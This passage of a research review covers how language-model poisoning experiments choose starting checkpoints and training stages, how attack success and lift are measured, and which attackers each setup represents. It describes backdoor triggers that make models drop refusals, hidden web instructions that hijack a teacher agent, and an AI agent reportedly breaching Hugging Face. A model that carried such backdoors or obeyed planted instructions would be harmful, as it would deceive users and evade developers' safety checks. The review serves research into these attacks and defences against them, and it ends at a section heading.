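# Choosing the starting checkpoint and training stage in language model poisoning experiments

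## Training stages, checkpoints and how attack success is measured

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds corrupted examples to a training dataset so that a model trained on it behaves in ways the developer never intended. Attackers have many opportunities to do this to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and feedback, much of it from outside the organisation doing the training. To find out how serious the danger is, researchers take a saved version of a model, train it on data they have partly corrupted, and count how often the attack works.

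That count depends a good deal on where in training the experiment begins and ends. Developers train language models in stages, and the same poisoned examples may affect a model that has only learned to continue text differently from one that already refuses dangerous requests. Any training after the poisoning can change the result again.

### From raw text to a customer's model

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and checkpoint for every training stage. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's weights from which further training can start. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the models.

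Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. A shorter "midtraining" run follows, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a run on long documents. The result is a base model, which has learned to predict text and has had no instruction or safety training, although this is not strictly true of recent models. The Olmo developers, for example, deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix.

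The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat, used about 2.15 million prompts at this stage, roughly 5% of them from safety datasets.

Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labelled. Some developers first train a reward model on the pairs to score responses, then use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, to train the language model to produce responses that score higher. This produces two checkpoints, the reward model and the tuned language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, and Olmo 3 uses it with about 260,000 pairs. Both methods penalise the language model for moving away from the reference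 model, a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint.

The developer's last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on another open model family, describes how this works. The model attempts a problem, and a program determines the reward by comparing the answer with the known solution or running the code against test cases. A coding attempt is rewarded only if it passes every test. Olmo 3 also mixes general chat prompts into this stage. The result is an aligned chat model, meaning a released model that has been through the developer's instruction, preference and safety training.

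A customer may then fine-tune the released model on its own examples, such as those from its support desk. This is usually SFT again, either on downloaded weights or through the developer's paid service.

| Stage | Training data | Checkpoint left behind (7B Instruct line) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, midtraining, long documents | About 6 trillion tokens of text | Olmo-3-1025-7B (base model) |
| SFT | 2.15 million prompts with responses | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT |
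| DPO | 260,000 preference pairs | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code and chat prompts | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct (aligned chat model) |
| Customer's fine-tune | The customer's own examples | A private checkpoint |

The table omits a step between the base model and Instruct SFT. Instruct SFT started from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, a sister model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because starting there raised the benchmark average from 44.5 to 47.8. So anyone who poisons the Instruct SFT data and follows the published recipe is poisoning the model's second round of SFT.

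Other developers arrange the stages differently. The coding model in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes straight from SFT to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so it has no reward model to poison. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses checkable rewards first and judge-based rewards later, to limit how long the model can learn to game a fallible judge. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses six Olmo models that went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. "Before preference training" therefore refers to different checkpoints in different pipelines.

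### Where refusals come from

Most poisoning experiments on chat models try to make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse, so the stage at which refusal appears matters. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, ran the same safety tests on checkpoints from five model families and concluded that models acquire most of their safety during instruction tuning. On one multilingual test, harmful prompts succeeded 19.8% of the time against the Llama 3.1 base model and 0.8% against its aligned version.

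The pattern has exceptions. The base model of Apertus 1.5 complied with only 0.4% of the prompts on that test, about the same as its finished version. It also refused 29.6% of the harmless questions in a test of excessive caution, so it had evidently learned to refuse before any SFT. The Olmo 3 base model complied with 5.7% of the prompts, compared with 6.8% after SFT and 2.1% for the finished version. Experimenters therefore have to measure how readily a model refuses rather than infer it from the label "base".

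### The supervised fine-tuning loss

SFT is the stage at which two of the three setups compared below insert their poison, and its loss function is short. Let the dataset hold $N$ examples, each a prompt $x_i$ with a target response $y_i$ of $T_i$ tokens, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

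The loss for one example is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of the target response, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the examples, which makes the target responses more likely.

A poisoned example contributes to this sum in the same way as a clean one. If its target is a compliant answer to a harmful request, training makes that answer more likely after that request.

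The starting checkpoint does not appear in the loss formula, unlike the reference model in the DPO and PPO objectives, but it still matters because optimisation starts from it. As an invented example, suppose a base model gives the target's first word a probability of 0.5 and an aligned chat model gives it 0.01. The first term of the loss is then 0.69 for the base model and 4.61 for the chat model. The chat model has to change more to produce the target, but the example also gives it a larger gradient at the start of training. Experiments are needed to determine which effect dominates after a full training run.

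### Backdoors, triggers and attack success

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that some authors use "poisoning" only for tampering with training data, while others also include attackers who control the training procedure and hand over a finished, compromised model. They call the second case model poisoning. In data poisoning, the victim trains the model, though many papers assume that the attacker knows the training procedure in advance.

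A backdoor is a behaviour that the attacker trains the model to show only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be an odd string of letters, a writing style or an ordinary sentence. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) appended the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" to harmful requests in the SFT data and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. If the backdoor works, the model still refuses harmful requests unless they contain the phrase.

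The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. If $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is prompt $x$ with the trigger added and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of responses that count as the attacker's behaviour, then

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x}\left[\pi(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\right]$$

ASR without the trigger is the same share, measured on the same prompts with the trigger left off. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, reports both rates. Both are needed because a high ASR with the trigger indicates a backdoor if the rate without it is low, but a model that has stopped refusing if that rate is also high. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the refusal examples, ASR right after SFT passed 90%, while the rate without the trigger stayed near zero.

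Readers familiar with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) may know "attack success rate" in a different sense from the one used in poisoning experiments. Neuwinger and colleagues use it for the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, with no poison or trigger involved.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends heavily on what counts as a success. Sanderson and colleagues count a nonsensical reply as a failed attack. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any non-refusal of a harmful request as a success when the attack is a jailbreak. If a hypothetical set of 100 triggered prompts drew 30 compliant answers, 20 refusals and 50 gibberish replies, the ASR would be 30% under the first rule and 80% under the second.

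Base models make this a practical problem because they often ramble instead of answering. In one English test by Neuwinger and colleagues, fewer than half of the Llama 3.1 base model's replies were fit to score, and its recorded attack success was 0.0%. The same model had the worst result on the multilingual test above. The choice of judge also adds noise. When the team had two other language models re-mark a sample of replies to harmful prompts, the new marks matched the original judge's on only 71% and 74% of the replies.

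### Attack lift

A raw ASR mixes what the poison did with what the model would have done anyway. Attack lift separates them. It is the ASR of the poisoned model minus the ASR, on the same triggered prompts, of a model trained identically on clean data:

$$\text{Lift} = \text{ASR}(M_{\text{poisoned}}) - \text{ASR}(M_{\text{clean}})$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Clean-trained model, trigger present | Poisoned model, trigger present | Attack lift | Poisoned model, no trigger |
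|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 90% | 50 points | 42% |
| Model B | 2% | 52% | 50 points | 3% |
| Model C | 85% | 90% | 5 points | 88% |

Model A complies with 40% of harmful requests without the attack and 90% once it is poisoned and triggered, a lift of 50 points. Model C also reaches 90%, but the poison barely raised its compliance. A paper that reported only the attack success rate (ASR) would make these two attacks look equally strong. Model B has the lowest ASR of the three but the same lift as A.

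Isolating the poison's effect requires a clean-trained twin, a model trained from the same starting checkpoint with the same settings and scored by the same judge, but without poisoned examples. Sanderson and colleagues include such a run, with the poison set to 0%. Two comparisons that skip this extra training run can mislead. Subtracting the poisoned model's own rate without the trigger would credit the phrase's ordinary effect to the backdoor, since a phrase that asks for an honest answer might sway a model that never saw any poison. It would also miss any damage the poison did to refusals in general. Comparing the poisoned model with the starting checkpoint before any fine-tuning may credit the poison with an effect of the clean examples, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself, a finding by Qi and colleagues that Sanderson and colleagues cite.

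Lift cannot exceed 100 points minus the clean model's rate, so Model A could never show more than 60, and a small lift on a permissive model may only mean that there was little room to rise. Lift also carries the sampling error of two measurements. With 250 test prompts, the number Sanderson and colleagues use for most of their evaluations, a lift from 40% to 90% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way, assuming the two samples are independent. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

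### Two choices in every experiment

Much of the published work uses one of three setups. In the first, the experimenter starts from a base model and poisons its first supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the second, the experimenter starts from a model that has already been through SFT and poisons the preference data used in the middle of post-training. In the third, the experimenter starts from an aligned chat model and poisons a customer's final fine-tune. Each setup represents an attacker with access to a different dataset.

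Each setup combines a choice of checkpoint with a choice of pipeline position. The checkpoint is the set of weights from which the poisoned training starts. The pipeline position includes the stage at which the poison enters and the stages before and after it.

An experiment can vary the starting checkpoint while keeping the later training stages fixed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) does this without any poison, applying identical SFT and DPO to models that differ only in the final stretch of pretraining. The model whose final stretch was safety-oriented was slightly less capable, and the shared later stages cannot explain that gap. Two checkpoints that are both called base models are therefore not interchangeable.

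An experimenter can also keep the same checkpoint and change what follows. They can poison a base model's SFT, then either measure the attack immediately or run clean preference training and measure how much of the lift survives (its retention). Sanderson and colleagues did both, and their backdoor worked more than 90% of the time after SFT but almost never after clean PPO.

The effect of the training stages before poisoning is harder to isolate, because changing them always changes the starting checkpoint too. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) show that a model's behaviour can differ between neighbouring stages. They filled the prompt with example conversations and then made a harmful request. Adding harmless examples made the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3.1 32B more likely to comply, but this effect was gone at the DPO checkpoint.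 Poisoning runs started from these two checkpoints would therefore begin with models that already behave differently.

Published experiments often differ in both starting checkpoint and training stage. Sanderson and colleagues start from what they describe as a pretrained base model and follow the poisoned SFT with preference training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) includes fine-tuning experiments that start from two aligned chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, and measures the result directly after fine-tuning. The two papers differ in the starting checkpoint, the training stages before and after poisoning, and the datasets, so if one attack succeeds more often, a reader cannot tell why from the success rates alone.

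Sanderson and colleagues list two of their models as "Llama-3 8B" and "Qwen3 8B", but each name could refer to a base release or a chat release. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of dialect in chat models, gives the full name of every checkpoint it uses at each stage, along with the hash of the downloaded files. If a poisoning paper did the same, readers could at least identify its starting checkpoint.

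## Which attacker each setup represents

The right checkpoint to poison depends on which attacker the experiment represents. A contractor who writes training examples for a developer and a customer who uploads a file to a fine-tuning service may want the same backdoor, but they poison different models, and the developer continues training only the one the contractor poisoned. An experimenter should therefore choose the attacker first, then the checkpoint and training stage that match.

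Published work often skips this step. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) sorted earlier attacks by how much of the data and the model the attacker controls. Most of those attacks assume an attacker who can insert or alter training data, and He and colleagues judge that the papers do too little to justify that assumption. The term "fine-tuning attack" also doesn't specify the starting checkpoint. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that the timing of an attack and the state of the model are independent, so an attacker can corrupt fine-tuning data for either a base model or a chat model.

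The starting checkpoint that matches an attacker is the set of weights the victim loads before training on the dataset the attacker can change. The later stages are any further training the victim does before someone uses the model, and measurement comes after the last of them. The table applies this to the three setups and splits the customer setup in two. Its last two rows show, for contrast, attackers that none of the three setups represents.

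| Attacker | Entry point | Right starting checkpoint | Stages that follow | Where to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor, or publisher of a public dataset | Developer's SFT data | Whatever the developer loads for that round of SFT, often a base model | Preference training, reinforcement learning, perhaps a customer's fine-tune | After SFT and again on the released model |
| Annotator or labelling vendor | Developer's preference data | The developer's SFT checkpoint | Often reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The language model after preference training, and the released model |
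| Malicious customer | The customer's own upload | Aligned chat model | Usually none | The tuned model, with the provider's checks switched on |
| Third party who corrupts an honest customer's data | Part of the customer's dataset | The released model that the customer chose, usually an aligned chat model | Usually none | The model the customer deploys |
| *Contrast:* outsider who posts web text | Pretraining data | An untrained model or a mid-pretraining checkpoint | Every later stage | The released model |
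| *Contrast:* publisher of tampered weights | The weights themselves | The model the attacker tampers with | The victim's own fine-tuning | After the victim's fine-tuning |

The outsider in the fifth row has the least control and the least knowledge. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume this attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture, its clean data or any later stage, so they pretrain their models from scratch and test them after every stage. Publishing tampered weights counts as model poisoning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study a publisher who prepares a backdoor before release so that it better withstands the clean training a developer is likely to add. A contractor cannot do this because they have no model to prepare.

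### People who write the instruction data

The SFT setup represents an attacker who supplies some of a developer's prompts and responses. This could be a contractor, someone using a contractor's account, or the publisher of a dataset the developer downloads. An SFT example includes the response, so this attacker controls both the backdoor's trigger in the prompt and its behaviour in the response.

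Such a person may know very little about the victim. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) about the people who produce AI training data, follows a writer called Katya. She joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria for a good answer for Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Her managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for, so she could hardly have tailored an example to a particular checkpoint.

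An experimenter can design the poison without using details the attacker would not know. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the victim's chat template, the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins. They therefore wrote the poison that imitates conversations in 32 templates, excluding the one their own models would use. In SFT the developer applies the template, so the equivalent precaution is to choose the trigger and the wording of the poison using one model family and run the test on another.

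The starting checkpoint should be the one that enters the poisoned round of SFT. This is often a base model, but a contractor who wrote poisoned Instruct examples for Olmo 3 would have affected a model that had already been through SFT.

Most experiments leave out people who review the data, like the workers who checked what Katya's project produced. He et al. describe developers who supervise the writing and annotation of post-training data and then clean it, with Meta's Llama models as an example. Researchers who put poison straight into the training file skip these steps, so their attack success rate (ASR) measures what happens once the poison is in and doesn't account for the chance that a reviewer removes it. The developer will also test the finished model for safety, but a backdoored model can pass if the test never includes the trigger.

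### People who label preferences

Sanderson and colleagues poison preference data by swapping the preferred and rejected responses wherever the trigger appears in the prompt. An attacker needs control over both the prompt and the label to do this, but some annotators control only the label. Katya's second job at Mercor, for example, was to grade existing conversations between a chatbot and real users. A dishonest grader in that job could give bad marks to good answers but could not add a chosen phrase to a user's message, so the only available triggers would be words or topics that users had already brought up.

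An annotator who also writes the prompts can supply both the prompt and the label, and so can a vendor's employee who handles the files. An experiment meant to represent a lone annotator should therefore specify the labelling interface, or it may give the annotator the powers of the whole vendor.

Annotators who compare fresh responses can learn something about how the current model behaves, which SFT writers often cannot, but they have no obvious way to learn the training settings. The model they are judging is normally the developer's SFT checkpoint, so the experiment should begin there. Starting from an aligned chat model would mean training on the annotator's labels after preference training has already finished.

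If the developer trains a reward model, the corrupted labels affect the language model only through the reward model's scores. A reward model that prefers harmful answers after the trigger is a warning sign, but users interact with the language model, so the more important measurement is of the language model after reinforcement learning.

One attacker might reach both the SFT and the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues model this case with a single attacker who uses the same trigger at each stage. They also model separate attackers who have different triggers and know nothing about each other's data or aims. One worker can contribute to both kinds of data, since Katya wrote ideal answers and later graded conversations for the same vendor. However, nothing indicates that data from her two jobs was used to train the same model.

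### Malicious customers and victimised customers

The customer setup can represent two quite different people, even if the training run is identical.

A malicious customer controls the entire dataset and chooses the model by name. On a paid fine-tuning service, this customer cannot see the weights. Li and colleagues describe the customer's access as the ability to upload data and observe outputs. The provider is the victim and is also responsible for inspection.

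A malicious customer who only wants harmful answers from a private model has no use for a backdoor trigger. A trigger makes sense if the tuned model has to pass the provider's safety tests, or if the customer plans to offer it to other people as an honest product. An experiment on the first motive should include those tests, because the attack is meant to evade them. If the customer downloads open weights, no provider inspects the model and the customer could edit the weights directly, so poisoning their own data would be a roundabout way to tamper with it.

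A victimised customer tunes a model for an honest purpose on data that a third party has partly corrupted. The customer inspects the dataset and tests whether the tuned model does its job, so the attacker has to preserve the model's ordinary performance. The attack puts the customer and the customer's users at risk.

He and colleagues doubt that outsiders can easily tamper with this data, because customers usually collect it themselves and a small dataset is easier to check. Two other papers describe how an outsider could do it. One, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), considers an attacker who publishes a dataset that raises scores on a popular benchmark, which gives people a reason to train on it. The attacker could also poison the benchmark's own questions and wait for someone to train on those.

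*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) describes a company that trains an AI agent on records of browsing and tool use. The company may buy these records or record a more capable "teacher" model as it browses the web. In the second case, an attacker who owns a website can hide instructions in a page. If the teacher follows them, its harmful action enters the training set as an example to imitate, even though the attacker never touched the dataset. The attacker needs to know the agent's input format and available actions, which are often public in agent software, but doesn't need access to the weights or the company's training run.

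Boisvert and colleagues start from released Instruct checkpoints of Qwen and Llama, which they call "base models", meaning the models a company builds on. This choice suits a company that adapts someone else's chat model, so the experiment is an example of the customer setup. Wu and colleagues also start from instruction-tuned checkpoints in two of their three tasks.

The two customers also call for different comparisons. A victimised customer would have got the clean-trained twin if nobody had interfered, so the twin is the relevant comparison. A malicious customer never intended to train a clean model. Comparing against the twin still isolates the poison's effect, but the provider mainly needs to know whether the backdoor got the customer something that the provider's checks would otherwise have blocked. An experiment could test this by sending an openly harmful dataset through the same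 checks.

### From a customer's model to a developer's pipeline

Researchers sometimes use a finished chat model to study poisoning by a developer's contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* presents its fine-tuning experiments as a study of the instruction and safety training that follows pretraining, and suggests that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply data for that training. But both chat models in the experiments had already been through it, and the researchers tuned one of them, GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The results therefore apply most directly to customers who fine-tune a finished model.

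Such an experiment can still be useful to a developer. Developers may give a released model another round of SFT to fix a fault or add a skill, and a contractor's examples would then be used to train an aligned chat model. Comparisons within a single checkpoint may also hold at other checkpoints. The same researchers found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, both in pretraining and in fine-tuning a chat model. This gives some reason to expect the same pattern at the stages in between, which they did not test.

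The customer setup cannot measure how much of a backdoor survives the developer's preference training and reinforcement learning, because the poison is added after those stages. A developer also cannot treat the result as a worst case. The lack of later clean training may raise the measured success, while the aligned chat model's existing refusals may lower it. The customer experiment alone cannot establish which effect is larger.

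### How attackers might get access

The near-constant-number paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and others, treats poisoning through the public web as practical but calls the feasibility of infiltrating fine-tuning data "less well studied". Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as "usually privately curated and safe". But a private dataset can still contain the work of thousands of outsiders. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers often get instruction and preference data from third parties and cannot always verify it.

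Reporting on data vendors suggests that a determined person could get in as a low-level data worker. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undated investigation, found people on Facebook and WhatsApp trading verified accounts for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Workers in low-wage countries wanted European and American accounts because they paid more. One dealer said he obtained ten accounts a day, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his. The reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it, so the evidence for the size of the trade is largely the traders' own claims. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

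Quality control at the vendors has also failed at times. According to internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained and Futurism summarised, between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors on a Scale AI project for Google submitted gibberish, false information and text written by GPT, and many still got paid. Payment does not prove that the text reached a Google model. Scale AI evidently caught some offenders, since TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets in which the company had marked individual workers as "cheating".

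Spam getting past reviewers is weak evidence that a backdoor would, because the typical poison in these experiments is a detailed answer to a dangerous request, and a reviewer who reads even a sample for safety would probably notice it. A poisoned example would also pass if the reviewer reads nothing, which may be why the spam got through. Vendors also monitor their workers. Mercor required Katya to pass a background check and install monitoring software, and *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (Euronews, 2026) covers an accusation that Scale AI spied on its trainers.

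Hackers might bypass the workers and attack a vendor's systems. Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach in the spring of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, and unconfirmed reports said that the breach had compromised some customers' datasets. Meta suspended its work with the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). To poison a model, the hackers would have needed to change the files and get the changed versions into a training run, and the reported theft is not evidence that they did either.

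Hugging Face, the main public host of models and datasets, has had a breach too. In July 2026 an AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into its internal systems, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *ИИ-агент атаковал Hugging Face* on the Russian technology site iXBT. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how the intruder then moved from one system to another. The incident does not establish that anyone altered the data other people use to train their models.

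The evidence on tampered models has a similar gap. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model file and later altered the chat template so that the model would print the command to unpack it. Neither method involved training. Microsoft's security researchers still treat trained-in attacks as a practical concern. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints could lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

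These incidents make access by a contractor plausible and access by someone who has broken into a vendor conceivable. None of them is a documented case of a backdoor reaching a production model through post-training data, so a paper on either attacker should present the access as an assumption.

The case is simpler when people build models from public data, because whoever publishes or maintains a dataset can put poisoned examples directly into the training data of any model that uses it. Hu and colleagues drew the safety examples for their own clean pipeline from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. Sanderson and colleagues also used HH-RLHF, along with Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

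### When models do the labelling

The preference setup assumes that someone outside the developer decides which response is better. Some recent recipes leave that decision to a program or another model. Mellum2 skips preference training in favour of checkable tasks, so it has no preference annotator who could be the attacker. An attacker would have to corrupt the problems, reference solutions or test cases.

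For a similar reason, Sanderson and colleagues leave out GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at the same prompt against one another. They consider it robust to preference poisoning under their threat model. That robustness depends more on the source of the rewards than on the algorithm. The claim is plausible when a program computes the rewards, but a developer can also run GRPO on scores from a reward model, and corrupted preference labels could then still affect the language model.

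Other pipelines, such as Olmo 3's, keep both preference training and reinforcement learning, and Hu and colleagues copied Olmo 3's order of stages. The preference setup still applies to such a pipeline if the experimenter continues to the end of reinforcement learning. A result measured straight after DPO describes a checkpoint that the developer would not normally release as its final model.

If an AI judge picks the better response, label-flipping assumes a more powerful attacker, because the people who supply the prompts no longer supply the labels. The attacker must control the judge or edit its labels afterward. A weaker and perhaps more realistic attacker would supply only prompts or candidate responses and try to make the judge err. To represent this attacker, the experimenter should run the judge on the poisoned material and keep whatever labels it gives.

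Human work has also moved from rating responses to writing grading standards. According to 凤凰网, AI companies found that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough. They have since paid billions of dollars for experts to write detailed standards for good work in fields where no program can check the answer. A dishonest expert would corrupt a grading standard, which might affect the score of every response that a judge marks against it, so flipping individual preference pairs is a poor model of this attack.

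Boisvert and colleagues report that agent developers increasingly replace human demonstrations in their instruction data with records from a teacher model, which makes the website owner a more relevant attacker than the contractor. Rewriting the data with a model does not necessarily remove the poison. Wu and colleagues found that backdoors survived when a model generated new training examples from poisoned benchmark questions.

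Flipping labels in HH-RLHF represents an attack on a developer that trains on human comparisons, whether bought or downloaded, and a paper that does this should name that kind of developer as the victim. Katya's grading job shows that vendors still sell human judgments, but outsiders don't know what share of preference labels still comes from people, because large developers seldom disclose their post-training data.

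## Poisoning a base model's first supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to study an attacker who supplies instruction data is to mix poisoned examples into an instruction dataset, fine-tune a base model on the mixture and test the model as soon as training ends. Researchers settled on this design in 2023, when some well-known open chat models were little more than a base model plus one round of SFT. Stanford researchers made Alpaca, for example, by fine-tuning Llama on 52,000 instruction examples that an OpenAI model had generated.

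Some experimenters add poisoned examples to the clean data, while others replace clean examples with poisoned ones. Replacement keeps the dataset the same size, so the poisoned model and the clean model it is compared with train for the same number of steps.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues started from "LM-adapted" T5 checkpoints with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained on about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity tasks, for ten epochs (passes through the data). The poisoned examples trained the model to label any text containing the trigger, "James Bond", as positive. With 100 mislabelled poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified an average of 92.8% of negative passages that mentioned James Bond, across thirteen tasks it had never trained on. With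 100 correctly labelled poisoned examples, which a reviewer would be less likely to question, the rate was 55.6%.

Shu, Wang and colleagues used no trigger in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023). Their method, AutoPoison, asks a second model to answer ordinary instructions while mentioning McDonald's, or to refuse them with a plausible excuse. It then pairs each answer with the original instruction, without the added request, so the training example looks innocent. They put between 520 and 5,200 such answers into a dataset of 52,000 responses written by GPT-4. They fine-tuned Meta's OPT base models, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, with further runs on Llama-7B and Llama2-7B. The more poison they used, the more often the models named the brand. The attacker wants the behaviour on every prompt, so this is not a backdoor in the sense used here, and success is measured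 as the behaviour's share of all test answers.

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) uses a topic as the trigger. The poisoned model answers questions on that topic as if the user had added a hidden instruction, such as one to describe Joe Biden negatively. The researchers replaced 520 examples in the Alpaca data with poisoned ones and trained Llama 7B on the result, which raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 44.5%. Replacing only 52 examples raised it to 40%. In another version, the hidden instruction made the model insert a fixed, harmless line into any Python code it wrote.

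*Instructions as Backdoors*, a 2023 paper by Xu, Ma and colleagues, poisons the instruction instead. According to Fendley and colleagues, the attacker rewrites the instruction, for example in biblical style or with an unusual sentence structure, and leaves the response unchanged. The model can still learn a false association if the rewritten instructions repeatedly appear with the same correct answer. A reviewer who checks only the answers would find nothing wrong.

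### Two 2026 papers with uncertain starting points

More recent papers use the same procedure, but it is harder to tell which kind of checkpoint they start from. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) poisoned 20% of the Alpaca data, about 10,000 examples, to make models rude or unhelpful when a trigger appeared. They call the models they trained "instruction-tuned models" in one place and "base models" in another.

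Kim and Lee may have compared a chat model with a base model. Qwen's developers use the name Qwen3-8B for the chat version and Qwen3-8B-Base for the pretrained version, whereas Meta uses the plain Llama 2 name for the pretrained version. A meaningless token, "cf", made Llama2-7B rude in 83.5% of its replies but Qwen3-8B in only 48.6%. Kim and Lee suggest that Qwen3 was less affected because it was pretrained on far more text, about 36 trillion tokens compared with 2 trillion. If they used the chat version of Qwen3-8B, its instruction and preference training could explain the gap equally well.

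The paper's main contribution is a defence in which the developer adds four triggers of their own during the poisoned SFT, each paired with a string of random words, so that the model learns to treat all triggers alike. A short second round of training on 128 clean examples, with and without the developer's triggers, then teaches the model to ignore them. This cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 4% for every trigger on Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B. The defence must be applied during the poisoned round of SFT, so it can help a developer who distrusts a contractor's data but not someone who downloads the finished model.

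*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri et al., 2026) fine-tuned twelve models on 1,000 clean examples plus 10 poisoned ones. The poison makes the model include a chosen word, such as "Guatemala" or "1997", when it does one kind of writing task, so the task itself is the trigger. On a poem-writing task, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and settings, and eleven of the twelve models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable setting. The paper calls the victim a "pre-trained base model", but its sample configuration file names gemma2-9b-it, the instruction-tuned release of Gemma 2, so the results probably describe, at least in part, a customer's fine-tune of a chat model.

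| Experiment | Starting checkpoint | Clean data | Poisoned examples | Main result | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | T5 (LM-adapted), 770M to 11B | About 5,000 examples from ten tasks | 100 | 92.8% of negative passages labelled positive (3B) | None |
| Shu and colleagues | OPT 350M, 1.3B and 6.7B; Llama-7B; Llama2-7B | 52,000 GPT-4 responses | 520 to 5,200 | Brand mentions rose with the share of poison | None |
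| Yan and colleagues | Llama 7B | 52,000 Alpaca examples | 520 | Negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5% | None before the main test |
| Kim and Lee | Llama2-7B, Qwen3-8B and two smaller models; base or chat unclear | 52,000 Alpaca examples | About 10,000 | 83.5% rude replies after "cf" (Llama2-7B) | 128 clean examples, as a defence |
| Sun and colleagues | Twelve models, 2B to 32B; probably chat releases | 1,000 examples from 20 tasks | 10 | 38.8% average ASR | None |

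The success rates in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The papers also disagree on whether larger models are easier to poison. Fendley and colleagues highlight Wan and colleagues' finding that they are. This held for the James Bond attack, in which the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. But when Wan and colleagues tried to make models fail at any task that mentioned the trigger, the largest model's scores fell least, by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. Sun and colleagues found no reliable relationship between model size and vulnerability to poisoning.

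### What pushes the measured success up or down

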